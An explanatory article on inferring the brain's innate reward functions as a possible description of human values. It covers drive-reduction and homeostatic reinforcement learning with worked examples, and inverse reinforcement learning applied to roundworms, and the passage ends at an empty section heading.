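# Inferring the Brain's Reward Functions as a Model of Human Values

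## What it means to infer the brain's objectives

Inferring the brain's reward functions means working out, from theory and data, which events an animal's nervous system treats as good or bad when it learns. A newborn mammal seeks milk, warmth and contact, and avoids pain and cold, without being taught. The genome builds the circuits behind these preferences, and these circuits influence much of what the animal learns later. Neuroscientists study them to explain motivation, appetite and addiction. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, are interested in them as a possible description of what people care about. Anyone who wants an AI system to pursue those things needs such a description, and the brain's reward functions might provide one.

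### Reward, value and behaviour

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (an animal, a robot or a program) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. For example, a thirsty rat in a maze with water at one end wanders at first, but once it has found the water a few times, it heads there more and more directly.

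A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens to the agent and so tells its learning process what to reinforce. For the rat, drinking might earn a large positive number and each step a small negative one, for the effort. Value is the future reward that the agent expects from a state or an action. For a state s, textbooks write it as

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the steps that follow s, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, use a grid in which every step costs 0.04 and the good exit pays 1. With those numbers and no discounting (γ = 1), a junction three paid steps from the water has a value of 1 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.88, and a junction ten steps away has a value of 0.60. Neither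 junction holds any water. They are worth something to the rat only because of where they lead.

Behaviour is distinct from both values and the reward function. If an experimenter moves the water, the rat's values become wrong and its behaviour soon changes, but its reward function stays the same. Different reward functions can also produce the same behaviour. A rat that always turns left may be seeking water on the left or avoiding the smell of a cat on the right, and an observer who records only the turns cannot tell which. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data could in principle single out one answer. It affects every method of inferring rewards.

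An innate drive, or primary reward, is a source of reward or punishment that the genome builds. Examples are thirst, hunger, pain and the wish for company. A learned reward, or secondary reward, is something that has become rewarding through experience, such as money. For a young songbird, a learned reward is the similarity between its own notes and the song of the older bird that tutored it. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI systems safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) describe learned rewards as highly dependent on the environment but strongly constrained by the innate ones. They call it an open question how the brain gets from innate rewards to learned ones.

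The distinction between a learned reward and a thing of high value is not always clear. A banknote might matter to someone only because it leads to food and shelter, as the junction matters to the rat. Or the brain may have come to treat money as rewarding in itself. If money stopped buying anything, the person should soon lose interest in it in the first case, but stay interested for longer in the second.

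### Architecture, learning rule and objective

An engineer who builds an artificial neural network chooses an architecture (which units exist and how they connect), a learning rule (the procedure that changes the strengths of the connections) and an objective. The objective is usually a loss function, a quantity that the system adjusts itself to reduce. For a network that labels photographs, the loss measures how wrong the labels are, and for a language model in its first stage of training, it measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. A reward function with its sign reversed is one kind of loss function. Training, not the engineer, determines what each unit in the network responds to.

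In 2019 Blake Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists describe brains in the same three terms, architecture, learning rule and objective. An adult brain contains billions of neurons with complicated response properties, and a short description of what the brain was learning to do, and by what rule, might explain many of them at once. Mineault and colleagues build on this scheme and regard objectives as the easiest part to transfer between brains and computers. Neurons and computer chips suit different architectures and learning rules, but a loss function can in principle move from one to the other unchanged.

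They also note that the environment could be added to the list, and *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, counts training data as a fourth design dimension. The addition matters here because two animals with identical objectives will learn different things if they are raised in different surroundings, so an objective alone doesn't determine what the adult will be like.

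*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) makes two claims that give a more literal meaning to the idea that a brain has loss functions. The first is that the brain can assign credit: when an outcome is bad, it can adjust each of a great many connections according to what that connection contributed. The second is that the brain has mechanisms for specifying which cost function (the paper's term for a loss function) a given network in it will be subject to. These claims are narrower than saying that the brain optimises something, which Marblestone, Wayne and Kording concede can be said of almost any process. For example, physicists describe a thrown ball as minimising a quantity called action, and biologists describe evolution as maximising fitness.

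Credit assignment is the harder part to believe. The simplest method is to change one connection slightly, check whether the loss fell, and keep the change if it did, but this is far too slow in a large network. Artificial networks instead use backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the loss, for all the connections together. Marblestone and colleagues argue that the brain has an approximate equivalent, and they list several circuits that could supply one. They also cite evidence that human movement is close to optimal, for instance in how little energy it uses. This is weak support, since evolution could have tuned movement directly without giving the brain any general means of optimising. They accept that genes specify some circuits in advance and leave little to learn.

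### Many cost functions instead of one

Their boldest hypothesis is that the brain has many loss functions, which differ between brain areas, change as the animal develops, and were shaped by evolution. Machine learning, by contrast, mostly relies on a few mathematically simple ones. Their argument starts from a weakness of general-purpose learning. If a system only looks for statistical patterns in what it sees, nothing directs it to learn the particular things an animal needs, let alone to learn them in a useful order.

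Hands, for example, are statistically unremarkable in an infant's view of the world, yet an infant needs to notice them to learn what people do. The journal version of the paper, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, draws on a computer model that Shimon Ullman and colleagues published in 2012. The model starts with one crude rule that picks out "movers", things that set other things in motion. Movers are often hands, so the model can use them to learn to recognise hands by appearance. With a face detector added, it also learns to judge the direction of a gaze, using the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. The face detector could itself start from something very simple, such as two dark dots above a horizontal line.

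In Ullman's model, a learner trained by a crude detector ends up better than the detector, because it relies on different cues (shape and position relative to the body, where the original rule used motion) and the cues then correct one another. This shows that a small innate rule would be enough to start the process, but not that infants use that rule. In 2016, psychologists were still testing whether they do.

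Birds provide more natural examples. Young indigo buntings memorise the pattern of the night sky before they leave the nest, and months later they use it to set their direction when they migrate. Ducklings form a template of their mother and use it to generate goals, such as staying near her, that help them learn to forage. In both cases, an inherited programme determines what the animal learns about and when, and experience supplies the content.

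A cost function can train part of an infant's cortex to detect faces without the infant wanting anything, so it is not a reward in the ordinary sense. Adam Marblestone's more recent essay in the magazine Asterisk comes closer to describing rewards of that kind. Marblestone, who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argues that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but that training signals remain underexplored. Evolution could not simply reward an animal for surviving or reproducing, because the signal would arrive too late to teach it anything, when the animal was already dead or had failed to mate. On his account, evolution instead produced intermediate rewards for food and warmth, but also for play, exploration and social bonding, which benefit the animal only later.

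He adds that the scaffold varies with a species' way of life. Beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, young squirrels to attend to acorns, and humans to attend to other people's faces and voices, even though all three have much the same machinery for learning. He places these signals mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain that form most of what the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. Evolved rewards are therefore stand-ins for survival and reproduction. Sweet, fatty food is rewarding because eating it was once linked to survival, and it stays rewarding even when that link is gone. Recovering the whole set of drives would show what the brain reinforces, which can differ from what helped its ancestors to reproduce.

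As evidence, Marblestone points to a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if the genome stored many detailed teaching signals there. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require specialised cells anyway, so the finding is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone himself called the idea that specific loss functions have been neglected a personal hunch, and he described Byrnes's theory as very speculative.

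### Three routes to the brain's objectives

The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, which they revised in 2025, sets out three ways of getting from such hunches to actual functions.

One way to infer the brain's objectives is to compare artificial neural networks with brains. Researchers train networks on different objectives, show the networks and an animal the same images or sounds, and check which network's internal activity best matches the neural recordings. If one objective clearly produced the best match, that would be evidence that the brain area had learned under a similar objective. So far this work has dealt mostly with perception and movement, so even a clear result would be more informative about how an animal perceives and moves than about what it wants.

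Another approach is to infer rewards directly. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. Recordings from the brain's reward circuits could help, because many dopamine neurons appear to signal the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In principle, a researcher who can measure this error and estimate the expected reward can infer the reward received.

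The remaining route is to catalogue the drives that are evolutionarily old, partly by comparing species, and then to build simulated agents that have them. If humans share a drive with mice, experimenters can study it in mice with tools that nobody could use on people.

Whichever route researchers take, the reward function they are trying to infer differs from a textbook one in four ways, according to the roadmap. First, the brain's rewards are internal. A drop of juice is an event in the world, and the brain has to turn it into a reward. Second, they have many components, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition. Third, they are homeostatic, so the same thing becomes less rewarding, and sometimes unpleasant, as the animal gets more of it (one theory makes reward equal to the fall in bodily need). Fourth, they change over a lifetime, with age and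 social setting, so even one person has no fixed reward function.

The mathematics still works if the "state" in the formula for value includes the rat's water balance, age and companions, because the reward can then be a fixed function of the state. But anyone inferring the reward has to measure the rat's internal state as well as the maze.

Knowledge of the drives is also uneven. Mineault and colleagues report that researchers understand the pathways for food relatively well, partly because drug developers target them to treat obesity. Researchers know much less about the drives behind affection, parental care and social recognition, which is unfortunate because these seem most likely to matter for how people treat each other.

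### From drives to values

Inferring the brain's objectives interests AI safety researchers because much of their worry concerns objectives that are easy to write down but disastrous to pursue. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips takes apart the world, including people, for raw material. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an agent with rewards modelled on human ones would probably behave very differently. Homeostatic drives would make each further paperclip worth less to it, and prosocial drives would make it averse to causing suffering.

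Human drives also lead people to wage war and favour their own kind, so the roadmap suggests screening human reward functions, keeping the useful ones and discarding those behind aggression or the pursuit of power. This is sensible, but it requires a standard for which drives are good, and that standard cannot simply be the drives themselves. It has to come from what people approve of on reflection.

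"Human values" here means what people care about and endorse, which can differ greatly from their innate drives. A person on hunger strike still has a working hunger drive but refuses food for a cause that no gene encodes. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, whose work the roadmap takes up, divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and the products of social and cultural evolution. Under that division, even a perfect list of the innate drives would cover only one of the three parts.

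The drives might still be the most important ingredient of human values. If the drives, together with an ordinary upbringing, reliably lead people to care about fairness or about their friends, then someone who knew the drives and how learning builds on them would know a great deal about human values. If culture and reflection mostly determine what people value, the same knowledge would explain why people care about anything at all, but little about what they care about. Whether knowing the drives would amount to knowing human values therefore needs to be tested. The answer depends on whether anyone can recover the drives from the data, and on how far the drives determine what people come to endorse.

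## Reward as the reduction of bodily need

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an event rewards an animal when it reduces a bodily need. Food rewards a hungry rat because it brings the rat's energy supply closer to what its body needs, and the rat then becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did to get the food. Hull's drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. It offers an explanation of where an animal's reward function comes from, which reinforcement learning lacks because a designer writes the agent's reward function. Bodily need is also a better starting point than defining reward as whatever animals seek, as some behaviourists did, because a physiologist can measure a need without watching what the animal chooses. The behaviourists' definition makes the claim that animals seek reward circular.

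Most psychologists later gave up the theory, for good reasons. Animals often eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit. Food injected into a vein relieves a need but doesn't seem to be rewarding. Money rewards people even though it doesn't relieve any need by itself. Models of the body as a kind of thermostat could explain how an animal gets a signal that it is time to eat, but not how it knows how to find food.

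Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), tried to repair Hull's theory by combining it with reinforcement learning. In their model, an animal is rewarded for reducing a bodily need and learns by trial and error which actions do so. A longer version, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), added simulations of animal experiments. eLife first rejected the longer paper, then accepted a revised version after an appeal and published the reviewers' objections with the replies.

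### Need as a distance

The theory describes the body by a list of variables, such as blood glucose, temperature and water balance. H stands for their current levels h₁, h₂ and so on, and each variable has a setpoint, h*₁, h*₂ and so on. The drive level D measures how far the body as a whole is from its setpoints:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the variables. The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive level rises with a deficit and how several deficits combine. When an outcome takes the body from Hₜ to Hₜ₊₁, its reward is the fall in drive level:

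r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

If the drive level rises instead, the reward is negative and the outcome is a punishment.

Suppose that food is the only need and that the drive D is the square of the food deficit (n = 2, m = 1). A meal worth 2 units, eaten at a deficit of 4, lowers the drive from 16 to 4 and gives a reward of 12. The same meal at a deficit of 2 lowers the drive from 4 to 0 and gives a reward of 4. If a rat with no deficit eats the meal, it overshoots its setpoint by 2, which raises the drive from 0 to 4 and gives a reward of −4.

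With water as a second need and n = m = 2, the drive level D is the square root of the summed squared deficits, which is the straight-line distance from the setpoints. A rat with a food deficit of 4 and no thirst has a drive level of 4, so removing the whole deficit gives a reward of 4. If it also has a water deficit of 3, its drive level is √(16 + 9) = 5. Removing the food deficit then leaves a drive level of 3, so the same food gives a reward of only 2.

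Neither formula is satisfactory alone. Under the first, thirst would have no effect on the reward from food, because the two squares are added. Under the second, a rat with a single need has a drive level equal to its deficit, so a 2-unit meal gives a reward of 2 whether the rat is starving or slightly hungry. Under the 2014 paper's condition, n > m > 1, the reward from food depends on both hunger and thirst. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the meal still gives rewards of 12, 4 and −4 when food is the only need. Removing a food deficit of 4 gives a reward of 16 without thirst but about 9.4 with a water deficit of 3.

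The 2011 paper gives the condition as m > n > 2, which must be a mistake. With n = 3 and m = 6, the drive level for a single need would be the square root of the deficit. The 2-unit meal would then give a reward of 0.6 at a deficit of 4 and 1.4 at a deficit of 2, so food would become less rewarding as hunger grew.

Under the right condition, the formula reproduces several familiar facts. Rats press a lever more times when the portion of food is larger or when they are hungrier. A shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The formula also predicts that animals avoid risk. At a deficit of 4, with D as the squared deficit, a guaranteed 2 units gives a reward of 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives 8 on average. These matches are only modest evidence, because a theorist can choose n and m to fit what is already known.

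A reviewer who identified himself as the author of the free energy principle, a theory in which organisms act to avoid improbable states, objected that arbitrary parameters undermine the claim to explain what an animal ought to do. The published paper treats n, m and the setpoints as products of evolution, and links a high drive level to states in which the species is rarely found. But it doesn't derive the parameters' values, so anyone who wanted to recover a rat's reward function this way would have to estimate them from data.

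An experiment that varies portion size could distinguish drive reduction from *Reward Bases*, a simpler rival model. In *Reward Bases*, the weight on each type of reward can be proportional to the distance from its setpoint, so a larger portion is always worth more to a hungry animal. Under drive reduction, the reward rises with portion size until the portion is large enough to take the animal past its setpoint, then falls. For a rat with a deficit of 1, a 2-unit meal earns no reward because it leaves the rat as far above its setpoint as it was below. The animal would have to commit to the whole portion, because an animal that could stop eating at any time would never show the difference.

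### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The central theorem states that an animal which maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints over time. The proof needs only a few lines. Let D₀ be the drive level at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the levels that follow. With the discount γ, the total reward is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive level appears twice, first with a minus sign, when the body arrives at it, and then with a plus sign and one more factor of γ, when the body leaves it. D₁, for instance, appears as −D₁ + γD₁, which is −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

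R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀. If γ is below 1, then 1 − γ is positive, so the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of later drive levels. The proof covers paths that end at the setpoint, but the result also holds for endless paths if the drive level stays bounded.

An animal with a drive level of 4 and γ = 0.9 earns a reward of 4 if it goes straight to its setpoint. If it first lets its drive level climb to 16 and then returns to the setpoint, it loses 12 and later gains 16, discounted to 14.4, for a total of 2.4. The formula gives the same total: 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.4.

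With γ = 1, both routes earn 4, because the animal regains on the way back everything it lost on the way out. Only the first and last drive levels matter, so the animal has no reason to prefer a safe route to one that nearly kills it. The paper concludes that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy.

One reviewer found this explanation of discounting bizarre. A body that has reached 45°C cannot return to 37°C, so the undiscounted detour is a problem only within the formalism, and he thought uncertainty about the future was a more plausible reason to discount. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. The reviewer seems to be right, because the need to discount arises from the theory's rewarding changes in the drive level. An animal that instead received a penalty equal to its drive level at every step would avoid the detour even with γ =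 1.

The two schemes are closely related. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point to a connection with reward shaping, a technique that gives a learning agent extra feedback without changing which behaviour is best. The connection is visible if one splits the reward in two:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = −(1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁ + (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁)

The first part is a penalty for being in need. The second is a shaping term, so it speeds up learning without changing the best behaviour. If γ is below 1, an animal that has learned perfectly would therefore behave the same under drive-reduction reward as under the penalty alone. This is an instance of the identifiability problem, and watching a well-trained animal would not solve it. Observing behaviour during learning or recording the reward signal itself might help.

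A simulation added in reply to the 45°C objection models how an animal might avoid lethal states without ever visiting them. An agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its setpoint and moved one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint, and among 100,000 such agents the largest deviation over 1,500 trials was 61 units. A random walk tends to turn back before it gets far, and the agent learns from each outward step that moving away from the setpoint is punished. The simulation has no lethal limit, so whether 61 units is safe depends on where one sets the limit. It also allows only one-unit steps, while some dangers, such as a fall or a poison, are more sudden.

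A reviewer of the revised paper made the more basic point that the theorem follows from how the theory defines reward. The authors agreed and added the words "within this framework" to their abstract. The theorem shows that drive reduction would make sense as a product of evolution, but experiments are needed to determine whether it evolved.

### Acting before the need arises

Anticipatory responses were the hardest for Hull's theory to explain. Once a rat has learned that a signal precedes cold, it starts to shiver at the signal, which raises its temperature above normal. This increases its drive, so by Hull's account the response should be punishing.

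Warming up before the cold arrives makes sense if future rewards are discounted. Suppose the cold will lower the rat's temperature by 2 degrees, and D is the squared deviation from the setpoint. If the rat does nothing, it spends one period at its setpoint and one period 2 degrees below, so its drive levels add up to 4. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, it spends one period 1 degree above and one period 1 degree below, and the total is 2. The 2011 paper shows that the best preparation is half the coming drop when the discount factor γ is close to 1 but not equal to it. At γ = 1, every amount of preparation earns the same total reward.

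The 2014 paper compares the theory with an experiment in which rats were given alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Each day the rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, and the experimenters measured their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. The temperature fell significantly on the first day, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to raise their temperature in response to the cue. After four sessions without alcohol this response had weakened, and when the injections resumed the temperature fell again.

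In the simulation, an agent sees the cue and chooses either to warm itself or to do nothing. Alcohol cools it less if it warms itself first, so it gradually learns to do so, and its temperature overshoots when no alcohol follows the cue. One reviewer suspected that such results came from tuning the parameters. Keramati and Gutkin answered that they had set the parameters using the eight training days and then used them unchanged for the later days. This is a fair test but not a severe one, because any theory in which the rat learns to compensate at the cue would predict an overshoot on the ninth day.

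The simulated agents also had only two options, a full response or none. Their average temperature changed smoothly because they chose the response more and more often, and because the curve averages 500 agents. The later preprint *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* argues that existing models of this family have no mechanism for anticipation to build up gradually from trial to trial.

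Another reviewer thought that the authors had reinvented incentive salience, a theory in which cues acquire value through learning and the animal's current state then amplifies or weakens that value. The authors replied that the rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so its current state would give no reason to amplify the cue's value. In their theory, the rat responds because it has learned that its temperature will depart from normal over the next few hours.

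### Taste as a forecast of nourishment

Food takes hours to digest, yet animals learn from it within seconds. According to the theory, the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a mouthful will do for the body, then calculates the reward from that estimate. The body's actual state changes only according to what the food contains. The link between taste and nourishment could have come from evolution or experience.

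The 2014 paper's account separates what makes an animal repeat an action from what makes it stop, and the paper tests this separation against an experiment on thirsty pigeons that David McFarland published in 1969. The birds first learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water. One group drank this water, while the other received it directly into the stomach through a tube. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The birds that could drink pecked the yellow key more and more, and then less as their thirst faded. The birds with the tube never took up pecking the yellow key, although its water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

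McFarland also varied how much of the water came by each route. The birds stopped when they had received a certain total, regardless of route. The model reproduces this too, with parameters fitted to the first experiment. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated benefit of zero, so it produces no reward, but it still hydrates the body and satisfies thirst. The model also predicts that birds that receive a larger share of their water by mouth will become sated sooner, because they will peck faster.

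Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids based on how well they rehydrated the body, independently of what happened in the mouth. The theory can still explain this if the brain corrects its estimates when the body's response contradicts them, but then the pigeons' failure to learn needs another explanation, such as too little time.

Animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. According to the theory, they do this because their brains overestimate how much it will reduce a bodily need. To infer a reward function of this kind, a researcher would have to know the animal's setpoints, its current state, and what its brain expects from each taste.

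Even a correct estimate of the current reward may not predict what the animal does next. According to the 2011 paper, habits depend on the state the animal was in when it learned them. A rat that formed a habit of pressing a lever when hungry may keep pressing for a while after it has eaten, although food is no longer rewarding. Other responses change as soon as the body's state does, sometimes even when the animal has never tasted that food in that state.

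### Bodies that change by themselves

The original theory assumes that the body's internal state changes only when the animal acts. An agent that reached its setpoints could therefore stay there forever by doing nothing, whereas a real animal uses up water and energy even while asleep. The theory also discounts future rewards by the number of actions before them instead of the time that passes, so waiting an hour between two actions reduces a reward's value no more than waiting a second.

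Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, removed both limits. In their version the reward at each instant is the rate at which the drive level is falling:

r(t) = −dD/dt

The value of a state then becomes V = D + ln(γ) × J, where D is the current drive level and J is the discounted total of all future drive. Because γ is below 1, ln(γ) is negative, so V is again largest when J is smallest. For γ = 0.9, ln(γ) is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the step-by-step version. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) contains the same result.

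Laurencon's team also trained a simulated agent that got hungry and tired, could walk, run or sleep, and had to find each resource at a fixed place. It started with no information about how its body worked. After training, it predicted less future discomfort near whichever resource it lacked. The researchers presented this as a proof of concept and didn't compare the agent with others.

Bodily variables also affect one another. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, in which a rise in temperature helps the immune system to recover. An animal that minimises its total drive over time may therefore accept a fever, even though its condition looks worse in the meantime. An observer who saw the animal warm itself beyond its normal temperature might wrongly conclude that its reward function included a preference for heat.

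### Overeating, money and curiosity

People eat when they are full and take drugs that harm them. eLife's editors raised this in their first decision, since it seems to contradict a theory in which behaviour keeps the body stable. In response the authors added a term T to the reward for very palatable food:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁) + T

Suppose that D is again the squared deficit, that a meal supplies 2 units, and that T is 8. A rat at its setpoint loses 4 from overshooting but gains 8 from the taste, so it eats. At a surplus of 2, another meal would raise the drive level from 4 to 16, and this loss of 12 outweighs the gain of 8, so the rat stops. In general, the rat behaves as if its setpoint had moved up by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. In the paper's simulation, agents that started 50 units short returned to their setpoint on ordinary food. On palatable food with the same calories,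 they settled above it and ate more in total.

This describes overeating well enough, but T is a second source of reward that doesn't reduce any need. The authors justify it with evidence that opioid signals in the brain can drive eating after an animal has had enough. Once the theory includes T, the theorem no longer guarantees a stable body. The formula for the shift is testable, since it predicts that food with more nourishment per mouthful should cause a smaller overshoot if it tastes equally good.

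Money raises a different difficulty, since many people go on wanting more of it and no organ monitors it. The theory can treat money as a learned reward. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggested in 2019 that people also set themselves financial goals that work like setpoints. This may be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test. A physiologist can measure a rat's water balance before the rat drinks. But if the only evidence for a financial setpoint is that someone stops earning at a certain sum, or reaches it and sets a higher target, any pattern of behaviour will fit the theory. Keramati and Gutkin advised caution about extending their model to money, social rewards and novelty, because none of these seemed to have its own regulatory system.

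Curiosity is the hardest of these cases to explain as drive reduction. In principle, exploration can help an animal reduce its drives later, since a thirsty animal benefits from knowing where the water is. But the agents in these simulations explore more or less at random, and nothing in the drive level makes a new place interesting to an animal that is fed and rested. Yoshida's group suggest adding a separate reward for unexplored states or for surprises, which they consider compatible with homeostatic reward. A designer can also build in a need for novelty that saturates, as *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) does with a need to explore that an agent meets by seeing new views. Either way, curiosity has to be added as another drive, and the theory gives no independent way to find its setpoint.

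### Setpoints and predictions

The most far-reaching challenge concerns the setpoints. Peter Sterling and other physiologists argue that the body regulates itself mainly by prediction, a process they call allostasis. Blood pressure, for example, rises before exertion and falls during sleep, and it would be odd to call either change an error. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* applies the idea to energy, which an animal does better to secure before running short.

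Allostasis combines the claim that animals prepare for needs in advance with the claim that their setpoints move. Drive-reduction reward already explains the preparation, as the shivering rat shows. In Keramati and Gutkin's account of allostasis, an expected demand shifts the setpoint, and the resulting error triggers a response directly, without any calculation of reward. They proposed an experiment to separate the two theories. If a rat can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold, then its anticipation is learned, goal-directed behaviour and more than a reflex. Newer accounts of allostasis would probably fit this result too. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), for example, describes an animal's dealings with the world as an extension of its metabolic control.

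Moving setpoints would matter more for inferring rewards, because a change in behaviour might then reflect either a new deficit or a new setpoint, and a researcher would need an independent measurement to tell which. The 2014 paper assumes fixed setpoints, but suggests that setpoints which adapt to experience could explain drug tolerance and obesity. A later model of cocaine addiction from the same research group uses an allostatic version of the theory, in which the setpoint can move.

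It is also uncertain whether a surplus counts as a need. The original formula treats a surplus and a deficit of the same size as equally bad, which suits temperature better than stored food. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes a variant that penalises only one of the two. Older models of regulation also had animals act only to stay above a threshold. The 2014 paper's prediction differs from theirs when a lever press that has brought 1 gram of food for an hour starts to bring only 0.125 grams. An animal that defends a threshold should switch directly from slow to fast pressing. One that tries to stay close to a setpoint should wait as long as usual, discover that the portion is too small, and press in a short burst before settling into a steady rate.

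Some critics doubt that the brain stores setpoints. A forum post, *re smtm negative feedback on negative feedback*, argues that the body has feedback control in a broad sense, but not necessarily a setpoint, a comparison with it and an error signal. Body weight might settle where the forces raising and lowering it balance, like the water level in a lake. According to the 2014 paper, one can still describe any such system by an energy function that is lowest where the system settles, and treat that function as the drive level.

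This is mathematically reasonable, though the energy function need not have the form of D, and its existence doesn't show that the brain uses it as a reward. A setpoint is a property of the animal and should stay the same if food becomes richer or easier to get, whereas a settling point depends on both the animal and its surroundings, so an estimate made in a laboratory cage might fail in a field. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to study the same animals in more than one environment.

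## Inferring rewards from animal behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an animal's behaviour. Unlike drive-reduction theory, it doesn't require anyone to identify bodily needs and setpoints first. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to find reward functions for artificial agents. Engineers soon used the method to fly model helicopters, but researchers only began applying it to freely moving animals in about 2018.

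### From choices to rewards

The researcher first describes the animal's world as a set of states and actions. For a mouse in a maze, the states might be the junctions and dead ends, and the actions might be turning left, turning right, going back and staying put. The researcher also needs to know where each action leads, which is easy in a maze.

The next step is an assumption about how the mouse chooses. If mice always took the best action, a single wrong turn would rule out every sensible reward function. Most methods therefore assume that the mouse is noisily rational. It usually takes the better action, and it errs more often when the alternatives are almost as good. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward, now and later, that the mouse can expect if it takes action a in state s. The probability of that action is then

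P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the mouse.

Finally, the researcher searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Suppose that a left turn leads to water with reward w, a right turn leads to a dead end with reward 0, and the delay is too short for discounting to matter. Over 100 visits to the junction, the mouse turns left 88 times. The formula gives a left turn a probability of 73% if w is 1, 88% if w is 2 and 95% if w is 3. The average logarithm of the probability of the mouse's actual choices (the average log-likelihood) is −0.43 for w = 1, −0.37 for w = 2 and −0.41 for w = 3, so the best estimate is w = 2.

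In a maze, changing the reward at one place changes the value of every place that leads to it, so the computer has to recalculate Q throughout the maze at each step of the search. Researchers hold out part of the data and check how well the fitted model predicts it, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any record of past choices.

The size of an inferred reward depends on how consistently the animal chooses. If a mouse turned left only 73 times, the estimate would be half as large (w = 1), whether the mouse was less thirsty or just distracted.

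### Worms that seek or avoid a temperature

*C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, remembers the temperature at which it grew up. It later heads for that temperature if it was fed there and avoids it if it starved. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, investigated how the worms do this. They kept worms at 20°C with or without food, then put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate without food that was warmer at one end. Each plate ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, and software tracked the worms for an hour.

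A worm cannot tell where it is on the plate, so the researchers defined its state as the temperature and how fast it is changing, both of which the worm can sense. They assumed that a worm tends to keep going as it was, with some random variation, and that departing from this drift carries a penalty. Under these assumptions, the probability of moving to a new state is proportional to the probability of drifting there multiplied by exp(v), where v is the new state's value. The researchers estimated v from the worms' tracks, and one can then calculate the reward.

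For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. They preferred rising temperatures below 20°C and falling temperatures above it, which brings a worm to 20°C efficiently. They also preferred to stay at a constant temperature, whatever it was. For starved worms, 20°C had a lower value than the temperatures around it. Like fed worms, they preferred a constant temperature, but they didn't use the rate of temperature change to escape 20°C.

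These patterns are unlikely to be artefacts. A model that included the rate of temperature change predicted the fed worms' movements significantly better than one with temperature alone. When the researchers scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, patterns as strong as the real ones hardly ever appeared. Worms without a pair of sensory neurons called AFD, which respond to changes in temperature, lost the preference for rising or falling temperatures and moved towards the cold.

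Both groups of worms had the same genes and had lived at the same temperature, but 20°C attracted one group and repelled the other. So the worms' genes cannot have fixed 20°C as a reward. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the worms learn to move towards 20°C by associating it with food, while their habit of following a constant temperature may be innate, but their experiment didn't test this. A researcher who had recorded only fed worms would have found a clear preference for 20°C but couldn't have told where it came from.

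### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

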